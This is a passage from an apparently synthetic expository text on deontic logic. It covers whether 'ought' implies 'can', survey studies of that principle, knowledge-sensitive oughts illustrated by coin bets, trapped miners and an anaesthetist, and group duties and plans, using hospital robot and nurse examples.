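- Actual possibility also requires all the ideal worlds to belong to the present moment.
- Ability requires all the ideal worlds to belong to the present moment, and at least one choice to consist entirely of ideal worlds.
- Normative ability requires that if a world is ideal, so is every other world in the same choice. The ideal worlds may belong to other moments.

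Under Van Berkel and Lyon's endorsement principle, which uses this ordering, anyone who accepts one version must also accept every version that holds in the logic it requires. Anyone who accepts ability must therefore accept actual possibility, since a choice that guarantees A contains a history where A is true. They must also accept logical possibility, because an agent with a duty that A and a duty that ¬A would have a duty that A ∧ ¬A, and no choice guarantees a contradiction. Normative ability is independent of all three. We can hold that nurses ought to be able to do their duty without holding that they always can.

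These commitments depend on the underlying logic. Someone who believes in moral dilemmas might say that the nurse who promised to be in two rooms at noon has two duties and can fulfil each of them. This view accepts that duty implies ability but rejects the inference from two duties to a duty to do both. The endorsement principle does not apply to someone who holds this view, because that inference is always valid in van Berkel and Lyon's models.

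For the versions that require the possibility of failure, van Berkel and Lyon also had to change what counts as a duty. They define a "deliberative" duty as O(α) A ∧ ◇¬A, and for control they use O(α) A ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬A]. The violability version then means that if A is obligatory and can fail, A can fail. They acknowledge that this may look ad hoc. This is a reasonable use of the word "duty", but it gives no independent reason to think that agents can always break their duties.

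### What Horty's logic implies

The dominance ought obeys the ability version: if ⊙[α cstit: A] is true, so is ◇[α cstit: A]. With finitely many choices, the proof is short:

1. At least one choice K is optimal, because strong dominance cannot form a cycle.
2. Since ⊙[α cstit: A] is true, every optimal choice guarantees A, so K does.
3. K contains at least one history h, because choices are never empty.
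4. [α cstit: A] is true at m/h, so ◇[α cstit: A] is true at m.

If α has infinitely many choices, any one of them either guarantees A or, by Horty's general definition, is worse than another choice that does.

The dominance ought does not imply that the agent can break the duty. Anything settled counts as a duty, such as that the doctor prescribed the dose this morning, and the robot cannot fail in it. Adding ◇¬A to the definition excludes such cases. The agent then always has a choice that does not guarantee A, because at least one choice contains a history where A is false.

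### Why accept the principle?

One argument that ought implies can is that duties are supposed to guide what we do. *Does ought imply can?* (Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa, 2017) suggests that ordinary people understand obligations as constraints on action, and that it would be rather incoherent for a constraint to stay in force when it can have no effect. For example, telling a robot to deliver a dose has no effect if a bed it cannot move is blocking its way.

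But we also use "ought" to assess what has happened. In *How “ought” exceeds but implies “can”* (2017), Turri distinguishes describing people's responsibilities from encouraging them to act, and argues that ability limits only the encouragement. If this is right, the guidance argument supports a principle about when it is worth *saying* that someone ought to do something, and an agent could still have a duty that nobody has reason to mention.

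Another argument starts from blame. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, reconstruct it from two premises:

- People are not to blame for failing to do what they cannot do.
- People ought to do only what they would be to blame for not doing.

One argument that people ought to do only what they can do has two premises. The first is that people ought to do only what they would be to blame for not doing, and the second is that inability always removes blame. Henne and colleagues doubt the second premise, because someone may be at fault for being unable. The first premise is also doubtful, at least for objective obligations. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled it has done something she ought not to have done, but she has a complete excuse.

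Peter Vranas's *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007) argues, without relying on blame, that obligations correspond to reasons for action, that these reasons correspond to actions the agent could perform, and that performing an action requires both ability and opportunity. "Opportunity" here means suitable circumstances, such as a clear corridor, so the argument does not establish the possibility of failure that van Berkel and Lyon include in the term.

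The argument depends on whether we can have a reason to do something impossible. If a child is drowning far out at sea, someone on the beach with no boat has a reason to want the child saved, but perhaps no reason to save the child. This example seems to favour Vranas, but a critic could say that we hesitate to say the person has a reason to save the child only because urging them to act would be pointless. Bart Streumer has defended the principle with arguments about reasons, deliberation and trying, but *Against Some Recent Arguments for 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Henne, Semler and colleagues, 2019) rejects them.

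### The missed lunch

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued against the principle since the 1980s, using cases where people make themselves unable to do their duty. In a version that Henne and colleagues describe, Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes thirty minutes. Adams decides he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when it is too late to arrive by noon. If inability cancelled the duty, Adams would have released himself from his promise by staying at home.

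Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. In the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant’s ‘ought implies can’ principle* (2016), he accepts that many people find this kind of verdict unfair, but thinks morality is like that. He proposes instead that "ought" *conversationally* implies "can". We often tell people what they ought to do as advice, so listeners assume the action is possible, but this assumption does not hold in every context.

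Peter Graham's *'Ought' and Ability* (2011) uses a different kind of case, in which a surgeon is about to kill a patient to give the organs to five others and has a compulsion that makes stopping impossible. It seems permissible for a bystander to use serious force against the surgeon. Graham explains this by saying that the surgeon is acting wrongly, and so ought to stop despite being unable to. However, it may also be permissible to use force against a driver who has fainted and whose car is heading towards a child. The driver isn't doing anything wrong, so the permission to use force does not by itself show that the surgeon is acting wrongly.

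Defenders of the principle can reply that Adams ought to have left at 11:30, when he could still choose to leave or stay at home and only leaving would get him to lunch on time. By 11:45 his duty to be there at noon has lapsed, but we can blame him for staying at home at 11:30. If he had left on time and his car had broken down, the duty would have lapsed too, but there would be no earlier choice to blame him for.

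The reply can also explain why Adams owes Brown an apology. When Adams stays at home, he can acquire a contrary-to-duty obligation to apologise, even if his original duty ends.

This account has more trouble with the time of the violation. It implies that Adams fails in his duty at 11:30, but he doesn't seem to have broken his promise until noon. If Brown cancels at 11:50, Adams has behaved badly without breaking his promise. We can describe this by separating the promise from the duty it creates. The duty lasts only while Adams can keep the promise, but he breaks the promise itself by not turning up. This seems sensible, although it concedes something to Sinnott-Armstrong, because a commitment still goes unmet at noon.

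The reply works less well for risky choices. Suppose that at 11:00 the corridor is clear and the robot has a duty to guarantee that the medicine arrives by noon. It takes the lift, which stalls at 11:15. The robot can no longer deliver on time, so the duty lapses, and we must place the failure at 11:00, when it chose the lift over the corridor. But it made the same choice on the history where the lift works, so it failed in its duty on that history too. This is an odd conclusion, because on that history the robot delivered the medicine twenty minutes early, but it isn't absurd, since a reckless choice can turn out well.

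### What people say when asked

Many philosophers think the principle is true because of what "ought" and "can" mean. Henne and colleagues propose a test. If "bachelor" entails "male", competent speakers who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, if "ought" entails "can", competent speakers who know that someone cannot do something should deny that the person ought to do it.

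Buckwalter and Turri, in *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), ran eight online experiments in the United States, with about 40 people in each condition. In one story, Walter promises to pick up Brown from the airport, but a serious car accident leaves him physically unable to do so. Participants chose between four statements that combined "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able", and 80% chose "obligated, but not able". The last experiment used the same story but asked some participants about blame instead, and 97% of them answered that Walter was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that common sense rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

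Kurthy and colleagues suspected that participants were only summarising the story, in which Walter first has an obligation and then has an accident. They gave 123 people the same story with three sets of answers. With the original answers, 88% chose "obligated, but not able". With answers that used "even if" and "because", only 5% chose "obligated, even if not able", and 88% chose "not obligated, because not able". With the original answers reworded to mention the inability first, the split was about even. In another study, 31 people accepted that Walter was literally unable and still chose "obligated, but not able". When asked what they meant, 23 of them said he no longer had the obligation after the accident.

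Kurthy and colleagues then repeated four of the cases with small changes to the stories. They first checked that participants understood that the person was unable to do the action, told them there was no correct answer, and asked whether the person was "still" obligated under the circumstances.

| Case | Buckwalter and Turri: has the duty but is unable | Kurthy and colleagues: not obligated |
|---|---|---|
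| A man in a car accident can't keep a promise | 80% | 99% of 127 people |
| A paralysed playground worker can't remove broken glass | 88% ("duty") or 98% ("ought") | 86% of 86 people |
| A lifeguard can't reach both of two swimmers | 93% | 79% of 42 people |
| A suddenly paralysed man can't save a drowning girl | 88% | 73% of 41 people |

The "because" clause in the new wording does not seem to have pushed people towards one answer. In the playground case, half the participants saw answers without that clause, and 84% of them still chose "not obligated".

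Confusion about time cannot explain all of Buckwalter and Turri's results. In one version of the drowning case, the man's legs have been paralysed since birth, so he was never able to save the girl. Of the participants, 95% answered that he ought to save her but could not, and 85% gave the corresponding answer in a follow-up about "duty". Kurthy and colleagues retested only the version with sudden paralysis. But the lifeguard was never able to save both swimmers either, and the new questions reversed that result, so the wording has a large effect even when nobody loses an ability.

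Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested cases where the inability is the agent's own fault. Participants rated, on a scale from −50 to 50, how far they agreed that at 11:45 Adams still ought to keep his lunch date. 68% disagreed when his car had broken down, but 60% agreed when he had deliberately stayed at home.

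Chituc and colleagues also asked 195 people about a breakdown that was not Adams's fault, and found that "ought" ratings correlated with blame ratings but not with "can" ratings. This is weak evidence against a link between "ought" and ability, because everyone read that Adams could not keep his promise, so there was little real disagreement about ability that could correlate with the "ought" ratings. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed a later experiment from the same research, looking only at people who denied that the agent could act, and found a correlation between "ought" and "can" (r = 0.32).

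The missed lunch remains the most difficult result for defenders of the principle. Hannon (2018), in *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, repeated the experiment with a follow-up question, and Cohen reports the figures. Seventy percent of participants agreed that Adams still ought to meet Brown. Of those, 58% then chose the statement that he ought to *have met* Brown and should have left earlier, over the statement that he is obligated to do what is now impossible. Therefore, at most 29% of all participants maintained that Adams was obligated to do the impossible.

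Though a minority, this is far more people than we would expect to call a woman a bachelor. Unless most of them misread the question, the result counts against the claim that "ought" entails "can" because of what the words mean. It fits better with Sinnott-Armstrong's conversational account, or with a strong association that has exceptions. Kurthy and colleagues accept that their own results are compatible with either an entailment or a conversational implication.

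The surveys bear less on whether the principle is true. In his lecture *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, Peter van Inwagen separates how to interpret such a survey from how it bears on the principle's truth. If Vranas is right about reasons, most people could be wrong about Adams. A survey also cannot refute a logic in which ⊙[α cstit: A] implies ability by definition. But it can show that ⊙ is a poor translation of "ought" in a set of hospital rules, if the people who wrote the rules expected duties to remain in force even when someone is unable to fulfil them.

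### Void, inconsistent or violated

Suppose a designer's specification includes a duty for the robot to deliver the medicine by noon, and a power cut has trapped the robot in the basement since ten. What happens to the duty depends on how the designer represents it:

| How the specification represents the duty | Effect of the power cut |
|---|---|
| As a dominance ought derived from the values of histories | Void: no choice guarantees delivery, so the duty does not arise |
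| As an assumption, with at least one ideal world and all ideal worlds in the present moment | Inconsistent: no model satisfies the specification |
| As an assumption, with at least one ideal world, possibly outside the present moment | Violated: the duty stands, and the robot fails in it on every history |
| As a violation specification in temporal logic | Violated: the formula becomes true at noon |

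If all ideal worlds must lie in the present moment but there need not be any, the duty to deliver leaves the robot with no ideal worlds. Every sentence is then vacuously true in all of them, so the robot has a duty to do everything, including not to deliver.

An inconsistency is useful before the robot starts work, because it alerts the designer to an impossible demand. It is much less useful at 11:00 on the ward, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Treating the duty as void avoids this, but a robot could then escape its duties by letting its battery run flat. The designer would have to add a duty to stay charged and a similar duty for every other way the robot might disable itself. It would also be easy to overlook the patient, because the robot's record would show nothing wrong.

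For most wards, it therefore seems better to count the duty as violated and to record separately whether the robot could have fulfilled it. If it could not, the record would also include the earlier choice or event that made it unable. Staff would then know that the patient still needs the medicine, and an investigator could tell a robot that let its battery run flat from one trapped by a power cut.

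## What ought an agent to do when it does not know what its actions will bring about?

An agent can have a choice that fulfils its duty without knowing which choice that is. Duijf, Broersen and colleagues (2021), in *Doing Without Action Types*, use the example of someone who must pick the queen of diamonds from a full pack lying face down. One of her 52 choices guarantees the queen, so she has the causal ability to pick it, but she lacks the epistemic ability because she doesn't know which choice that is. If the queen is worth more than any other card, the dominance ought gives her a duty to pick it. An investigator who looks only at what she could have guaranteed would find her at fault for taking any other card.

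### Adding knowledge to stit

Epistemic stit logic adds an equivalence relation for each agent α. The relation holds between two moment-history pairs when α cannot tell which of them is actual, so it divides the pairs into sets whose members α cannot distinguish. The formula K(α) A, read "α knows that A", is true at m/h when A is true at every pair that α cannot distinguish from m/h.

An agent α knowingly sees to it that A when it knows that it sees to it that A, written K(α)[α cstit: A]. We are unaware of most of what we see to. Duijf and colleagues quote Broersen's example of sending an email, which guarantees many results that the sender is not aware of.

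There are two obvious ways to combine knowledge with ability:

- K(α)◇[α cstit: A]: α knows that it has some choice that guarantees A.
- ◇K(α)[α cstit: A]: α has a choice by which it would knowingly see to it that A.

The person with the pack knows that one of her choices gets the queen, so K(α)◇[α cstit: A] is too weak to express epistemic ability. The other formula gives the right answer if we suppose she knows which position she is taking a card from but not how the cards are arranged. Whichever position she picks, for all she knows, the queen could be somewhere else.

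### Three bets on a hidden coin

John Horty devised three puzzles to show that we can't make the dominance ought sensitive to knowledge by writing K(α) in front of it. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes them as follows. Another agent places a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it. Agent α can then bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing. The puzzles differ only in what α gets for refraining.

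| α's choice | Coin is heads up | Coin is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | 10 | 0 |
| Bets on tails | 0 | 10 |
| Refrains | 5, 10 or 0 | the same amount |

The coin is already on the table when α chooses, so each column is a separate moment, and α doesn't know which is the present one.

Suppose that refraining pays €5. If the coin is heads up, α's only optimal choice is to bet on heads, and if it is tails up, to bet on tails. Either way α ought to gamble, so K(α)⊙[α cstit: α gambles] is true. But a bet placed without knowing which side is up could leave α with nothing, and at even odds it pays no more on average than refraining.

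If refraining pays €10, α should obviously refrain, because refraining earns as much as winning the bet, without the risk. But whether the coin is heads up or tails up, a correct bet is also optimal, so α has no duty to refrain. It is therefore false that α knows it ought to refrain.

If refraining pays nothing, only a winning bet is optimal, so α knows that it ought to win. This knowledge does not help α choose a bet. The case also violates an epistemic version of "ought implies can", because K(α)⊙[α cstit: α wins] is true but ◇K(α)[α cstit: α wins] is false, meaning that α cannot knowingly win.

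All three puzzles arise because the dominance ought ranks α's choices within a single column, as if α could see the coin. Putting K(α) in front picks out only what the two columns' rankings agree on, but α needs a way to compare whole rows.

### Two ways to compare rows

To compare rows, we have to know that betting on heads when the coin is heads up is the same action as betting on heads when it is tails up. Basic stit represents these only as different sets of histories, so Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, add action types. A type is a repeatable kind of action, such as opening a window, and a token is one performance of it at a particular moment. Their models label each choice with its type. [α kstit: A] is true at m/h when the type that α performs there guarantees A at every moment that α cannot distinguish from m. ◇[α kstit: A] expresses epistemic ability.

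Horty then bases an epistemic ought on types. One type is better than another if it does at least as well at every moment that might, for all α knows, be the present one, and better at some such moment. This gives sensible verdicts:

| Refraining pays | Knowledge operator before the dominance ought | Comparing rows |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | α ought to gamble | No duty to gamble or to refrain |
| €10 | No duty to refrain | α ought to refrain |
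| €0 | α ought to win | α ought to bet, but has no duty to win |

The reasoning is the sure-thing argument again, with the possible positions of the coin as the states.

Horty's approach puts two restrictions on the models. Indistinguishability must hold between whole moments, so agents never know which action they are performing, and moments that an agent cannot distinguish must offer the same action types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen object that no finite set of axioms is known for this logic once its language includes action types.

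Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, solve the puzzles without labels. In their models α cannot distinguish betting on heads at one moment from betting on heads at the other, but can distinguish it from betting on tails. The indistinguishability relation therefore already matches up the choices. They keep the dominance ought and call it the objective ought. The subjective ought, which we can write ⊙S[α cstit: A], has this definition:

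1. The counterparts of a choice L at a moment m′ are the histories through m′ that α cannot distinguish from some history in L.
2. L′ is subjectively at least as good as L when, at every moment that α cannot distinguish from the present one, the counterparts of L′ are at least as good as those of L. If other agents are choosing too, this must hold in every state.
3. A choice is subjectively optimal if no other choice is subjectively better.
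4. ⊙S[α cstit: A] is true when all the subjectively optimal choices guarantee A, and so do all their counterparts.

This produces the same verdicts as comparing types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 paper lists refraining as subjectively optimal even when it pays nothing, but this seems to be a slip. By the paper's own definition, either bet is better than refraining, since it does as well in one column and better in the other. The paper's conclusion that α has no subjective duty to win is still correct.

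Neither ought implies the other. When refraining pays €10, α has a subjective duty to refrain but no objective one, and when refraining pays nothing, α has an objective duty to win but no subjective one. The subjective ought also satisfies a stronger version of "ought implies can" than the objective ought, which requires only causal ability. If ⊙S[α cstit: A] is true, so is ◇K(α) A, which means that α can make a choice on which it knows that A.

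In this logic, if α has a subjective duty, then α knows it has that duty. This suits an ought meant to guide action, but it is an idealisation. Like other standard logics of knowledge, this one treats agents as knowing everything that follows from what they know. A tired nurse who has read two entries on a chart would count as knowing what they together imply, even without having noticed the implication.

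### Can stit do without action types?

Horty and Pacuit added a new operator because ◇K(α)[α cstit: A] does not express epistemic ability in their models. They compared two games in which α must bet on heads or tails, but can see the coin in only one. α has the epistemic ability to win only in that game, so a formula for epistemic ability should be true there and false in the other. In their models, however, K(α)◇[α cstit: α wins] is true in both games and ◇K(α)[α cstit: α wins] is false in both.

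Surprisingly, ◇K(α)[α cstit: α wins] is false even when α can see the coin. Indistinguishability holds between whole moments, so α cannot tell the history where it bets on heads from the one where it bets on tails. Because α doesn't know which bet it is placing, it doesn't know that it is winning.

Duijf and colleagues therefore keep the formula but change the models. Their procedure turns any of Horty and Pacuit's models into one without labels. Two moment-history pairs are indistinguishable in the new model if α could not distinguish them in the old one and performs the same type of action at both. They proved that, under Horty's two restrictions and provided that A doesn't itself mention knowledge, [α kstit: A] is true at a pair in the old model exactly when K(α)[α cstit: A] is true at the same pair in the new one. ◇K(α)[α cstit: A] then does express epistemic ability.

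This shows that the language does not need a special operator. It is less clear that the procedure removes types from the theory, because it uses the labels to decide which pairs to link. Someone who builds the new model from scratch must still decide that betting on heads is the same action in both columns. Duijf and colleagues have a fair reply, which is that giving two choices the same label doesn't tell us what they have in common either. For a robot with a fixed list of commands, the designer can link choices that carry out the same command. It is harder to say what links two occasions on which a nurse calms a patient.

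Duijf and colleagues also leave some technical questions open. Models produced by their procedure always meet two conditions:

- Own action: an agent knows nothing about what is happening now beyond what its own action guarantees.
- Uniformity: if an agent could make a choice on which it would know that A, it already knows that A is possible.

They conjecture that every model meeting both conditions corresponds to one of Horty and Pacuit's. They also doubt that the conditions are always desirable. The own-action condition excludes a robot that knows a nurse is lifting a patient at the same moment, and uniformity excludes someone who can open a window but isn't sure whether it is locked. It is an open question whether ◇K(α)[α cstit: A] is still the right formula for epistemic ability in such cases.

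### Ten miners

Comparing rows often leaves an agent without any duty, even when the right choice seems obvious. In *Ifs and Oughts*, Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) discuss a well-known example. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and water is about to flood the mine. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. If she blocks the shaft they are in, all ten survive, and if she blocks the other one, they all drown. If she blocks neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

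| Choice | Miners in A | Miners in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that she ought to leave both shafts open. She knows this is not objectively best, since blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more life. But the table has the same structure as the coin puzzle where refraining pays €5, and no row dominates another. ⊙S therefore doesn't require her to leave both shafts open, although most philosophers would call this her subjective duty.

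Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2021 logic adds the missing probabilities, assigning them for each agent to the pairs it cannot distinguish. A belief-based ought, ⊙B[α cstit: A], is true when every choice with the highest expected value guarantees A and so do that choice's counterparts. The rescuer then ought to block neither shaft unless she is at least 90% sure where the miners are.

She also seems to know that she objectively ought to block a shaft. If the miners are in A, she objectively ought to block A, and if they are in B, she objectively ought to block B. In both cases, it follows by closure under consequence that she objectively ought to block a shaft. Muñoz and Spencer (2021), in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, argue that she can know this and still ought not to act on it. A blog post, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), replies that we should give up closure instead,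 because it can't be true that she objectively ought to block a shaft if doing so would make things worse, as it would if she picked the wrong one.

Giving up closure would also deal with the coin puzzle in which α seems to know that it ought to gamble, since α might gamble on the wrong side. It doesn't help with the other two puzzles. When refraining pays €10, the problem is a missing duty, and when refraining pays nothing, the duty is to win, and winning could not make things worse for α. We therefore need an ought that takes account of ignorance whether or not we keep closure.

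Kolodny and MacFarlane draw a different lesson from the miners case. It seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuer ought to block A, and that if they are in B, she ought to block B. Since they are in one or the other, it seems to follow that there is a shaft she ought to block. To avoid this conclusion, Kolodny and MacFarlane reject modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q", for conditionals like these.

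We can keep the rule if we use separate operators for objective and belief-based "ought". If "ought" is objective throughout, the conclusion is true but doesn't conflict with a belief-based duty to block neither. The conditionals are false if "ought" is belief-based throughout, because the miners' location doesn't affect what she believes.

Caso (2025), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, objects that people also use "ought" in a way that fits neither reading. Suppose an adviser doesn't know where the miners are either, but knows that if both shafts stay open, A will collapse and all the water will go into B. Blocking A would delay the collapse and let the water spread evenly. The adviser can correctly tell the rescuer that she ought to block A. This "ought" depends neither on all the facts nor on the rescuer's information. Calculating ⊙B with the adviser's probabilities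 would handle the advice, but the operator would then have to specify whose beliefs count as well as whose duty it is. It still wouldn't make the two conditionals true. To explain why they are true, Caso proposes that "if" temporarily adds a supposition to the information we are using, and so accepts that modus ponens fails.

### When is ignorance an excuse?

Ramírez Abarca uses three categories of responsibility from Broersen. An agent is causally responsible for a result if it brought the result about, informationally responsible if it did so knowingly, and motivationally responsible if it did so knowingly and intentionally. In stit, the step from causal to informational responsibility is roughly the step from [α cstit: A] to K(α)[α cstit: A].

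Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2021 example shows why the step matters. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly for anyone who has eaten in the last eight hours. This patient had a full meal an hour before arriving, but the chart contains a mistake. The anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies. In their model she is 90% sure that the patient's stomach is empty:

| Choice | Stomach empty | Stomach full | Expected value |
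|---|---|---|---|
| Give the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three oughts lead to different conclusions. Objectively, she ought to withhold the drug, because the patient's stomach is full. She has no subjective duty either way, because neither row dominates the other. Under the belief-based ought, she ought to give the drug. She is causally responsible for the death, but she did not knowingly kill the patient, and she did what she ought to have done given her beliefs. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen conclude that there is good reason to excuse her.

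The verdict depends heavily on the numbers, though. Here a death is only as bad as a successful anaesthetic is good. If we make it worse than −9, withholding the drug has the higher expected value, and an anaesthetist who goes ahead despite a 10% chance of killing her patient no longer has this excuse. She would have to be much more confident, as someone who had just read a clear chart might be. Her duty in this logic also doesn't depend on where her confidence came from. A colleague who felt equally sure without opening the chart would have the same belief-based duty, but we would not excuse him so easily.

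The definition also allows her probabilities to depend on her own choice, which can make the belief-based ought contradict the subjective one. In a variation on the example, giving the drug is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the stomach is empty, and both are worth 0 if it is full. She subjectively ought to give it. But suppose she thinks the stomach is 10% likely to be empty if she gives the drug, and 90% likely if she withholds it. The expected values are then 0.2 and 0.9, so on the belief-based ought she must withhold it. These beliefs are strange, because nothing she does now can change what the patient ate. We can rule them out by requiring the same probabilities for such facts whichever choice she makes. If she also gives every possibility a nonzero probability, the choices with the highest expected value are all subjectively optimal, so every subjective duty is also a belief-based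 duty.

When an agent knows something also matters. *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (2019) distinguishes four kinds of knowledge that bear on responsibility. Ex ante knowledge is what an agent knows before taking its own choice into account, ex interim knowledge includes that choice, ex post knowledge also includes what everyone else chose, and the fourth kind is know-how. Those holding an inquest into the patient's death have information that the anaesthetist lacked when she gave the drug, and it would be unfair to judge her as if she had known it then.

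Lack of know-how can excuse an agent too. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's 2019 paper gives the example of doctors who ought to stop a patient's bleeding but don't know how. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a case that limits this excuse. Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant out of a pool and performs standard CPR. The infant dies, but would have survived if Anne had used the procedure designed for infants. She doesn't know that procedure because she left her training early to smoke, knowing she might miss something important.

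At the pool, Anne has the causal ability to save the infant but not the epistemic ability, so she has no subjective duty to do so. Her fault lies in an earlier choice, as does that of Adams, who stayed at home until it was too late to get to lunch. But Adams knew he was making himself unable to keep his promise, whereas Anne knew only that she was taking a risk. She never knowingly sees to it that the infant dies, so she is not informationally responsible for the death. Calling her only causally responsible would put her in the same category as the anaesthetist with the faulty chart. To separate them, we would need a category for knowingly taking a risk, which lawyers call recklessness, and a formula for it would have to include probabilities as well as knowledge.

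## What does a group's duty require of its members?

An agent can know everything about its surroundings and still not know what other agents are choosing at the same moment. In the earlier example, a robot and a nurse can each either lift a patient who has slipped down in bed or wait. The outcome is worth 10 if both lift, 6 if both wait and 0 if only one lifts, so under the dominance ought, neither has a duty to lift. But they could easily help her together, and it seems wrong to conclude that nobody ought to. The duty seems to belong to the two of them as a group.

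### A group's choices

We form each of a group's choices by picking one choice for each member and keeping only the histories those choices share. The robot and the nurse have two choices each, so the pair has four. Independence of agents guarantees that none of the four is empty. For a group Γ, [Γ cstit: A] is true at m/h when A is true on every history in the choice Γ makes on h.

Let S be "the patient moves up the bed safely". When the robot and the nurse both lift, [{r, n} cstit: S] is true, although [r cstit: S] and [n cstit: S] are both false. This is consistent because the "and" in "the robot and the nurse see to it" joins two names, not two sentences. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, mention that the philosopher Christopher Kutz found this pattern puzzling, since a true conjunction normally has two true parts.

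Adding members never reduces what a group sees to. If the robot alone guarantees a delivery, so does the group made up of the robot and a nurse asleep at home. Belnap and his co-authors also described a stricter notion, which requires an essential contribution from every member.

The group dominance ought, ⊙[Γ cstit: A], works like the individual one. Each state fixes a choice for every agent outside Γ. With finitely many choices, Γ ought to see to it that A when all its optimal choices guarantee A. In the lifting example, nobody is outside the pair, so there is only one state. The pair's choices are worth 10, 0, 0 and 6, so only lifting together is optimal. The pair therefore ought to see to it that both lift and, by closure, that the robot lifts, although the robot has no such duty of its own.

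Since the pair includes every agent and chance plays no part, its duties are the same as what ought to be. The Meinong-Chisholm analysis would also give the robot a duty to lift, because the robot lifts on the best history. This sounds right, but it assumes, as the gambler's duty to bet did, that everything outside the agent's control will go well. The robot would have this duty even if the nurse hardly ever helped.

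### Duties of groups and duties of members

Tamminga and Hindriks study these duties in simplified models where each outcome is either ideal or not. They show that a member can also have a duty that the group lacks. Suppose Angela can rescue a drowning person alone by swimming, and Bob can do it alone by taking a boat. Swimming is Angela's only optimal choice, so she ought to swim. But the pair does just as well if only Bob goes, so it has no duty to see to it that Angela swims.

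However, a group and one of its members can't have opposite duties. Suppose the pair ought to secure A and Angela ought to secure ¬A:

1. Take one of the pair's optimal choices.
2. If Angela's part in it is not optimal for her, replace it with an optimal choice that dominates it.
3. The result is at least as good for the pair, so it is still optimal and guarantees A.
4. Angela's part now guarantees ¬A, which is a contradiction.

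Two groups that share a member can have opposite duties. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's examples, Angela and Bob can guarantee the person's rescue, whatever Charlotte does, only by both swimming. They therefore ought to see to it that Bob swims. Bob and Charlotte can guarantee the rescue, whatever Angela does, only by both using a dinghy, so they ought to see to it that Bob doesn't swim. The three of them together ought to rescue the person, but have no duty about how Bob gets there.

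### Plans and member obligations

Tamminga and Hindriks connect a group's duty to its members through a plan. The members work out which group choices are optimal and adopt one or more of them as their plan. The plan then becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each member then has a *member obligation* to carry out their part of a group choice in the plan. The only suitable plan for the robot and the nurse is that both lift, so each has a member obligation to lift.

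Plans are harder to design when several group choices are equally good. Suppose Angela and Bob will save the person if both swim or if both take the boat, but not if they split up. If they adopt the plan "both swim or both take the boat", Angela may swim while Bob takes the boat. Each has then done their part in a group choice the plan allows, but the person drowns. To prevent this, a plan must be closed, meaning that replacing one member's part in any of its group choices with that member's part in another always gives a group choice that is also in the plan. The plan "both swim" is closed because it contains only one group choice.

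If all the members do their part in a closed plan, the group fulfils its duty, but a group can also fulfil its duty without its members doing their part. For example, if two people planned to swim out to save someone but both took the boat instead, they have saved the person without fulfilling their member obligations. Tamminga and Duijf, in *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, characterise the conditions under which plans coordinate a group successfully.

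Member obligations can also conflict with individual duties. When either Angela or Bob can make the rescue alone, they might plan for Bob to go and Angela to stay on the beach. Her member obligation is then to stay, but her individual duty is still to swim, because swimming works whatever Bob does. If she sees Bob hesitate, she should go. Tamminga and Hindriks allow for this by accepting that the reasons for an individual duty can outweigh those for a member obligation.

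They assume without proof that members who adopt such a plan must contribute to it. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, deny that a collective obligation implies any individual obligations to contribute. They also hold that a group can have obligations only if each member can see their situation from the group's perspective and has at least a general capacity to deliberate about what they ought to do together. The group dominance ought has no such restriction, so even two strangers who have never heard of each other can have a duty as a pair. This seems too permissive if we want to blame them for failing to fulfil that duty.

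### Expecting others to do their part

Without a plan, the robot has to respond to what it expects the nurse to do. Giving each agent a conditional duty to match the other's choice rules out a mismatch but still allows both to wait, as the orthodox ought does. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, because neither agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

Beliefs can determine which choice is better. If the robot thinks the nurse will lift with probability p, lifting has an expected value of 10p and waiting has an expected value of 6(1 − p), so lifting is better when p is above 3/8. Under the belief-based ought, a robot that thinks the nurse has a 50% chance of lifting ought to lift. But if each agent thinks the other has only a 30% chance of lifting, waiting has an expected value of 4.2 and lifting 3, so both ought to wait. If they do, the pair fails in its duty even though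 each agent does what it ought to do given its beliefs.

The robot can't easily improve its estimate of what the nurse will do just by studying her, because her action may depend on what she expects from the robot. A plan that is common knowledge gives each of them a reason to expect the other to lift, and on a ward, saying "lift on three" may be enough to establish one.

### Can we describe a group's conduct by describing individuals?

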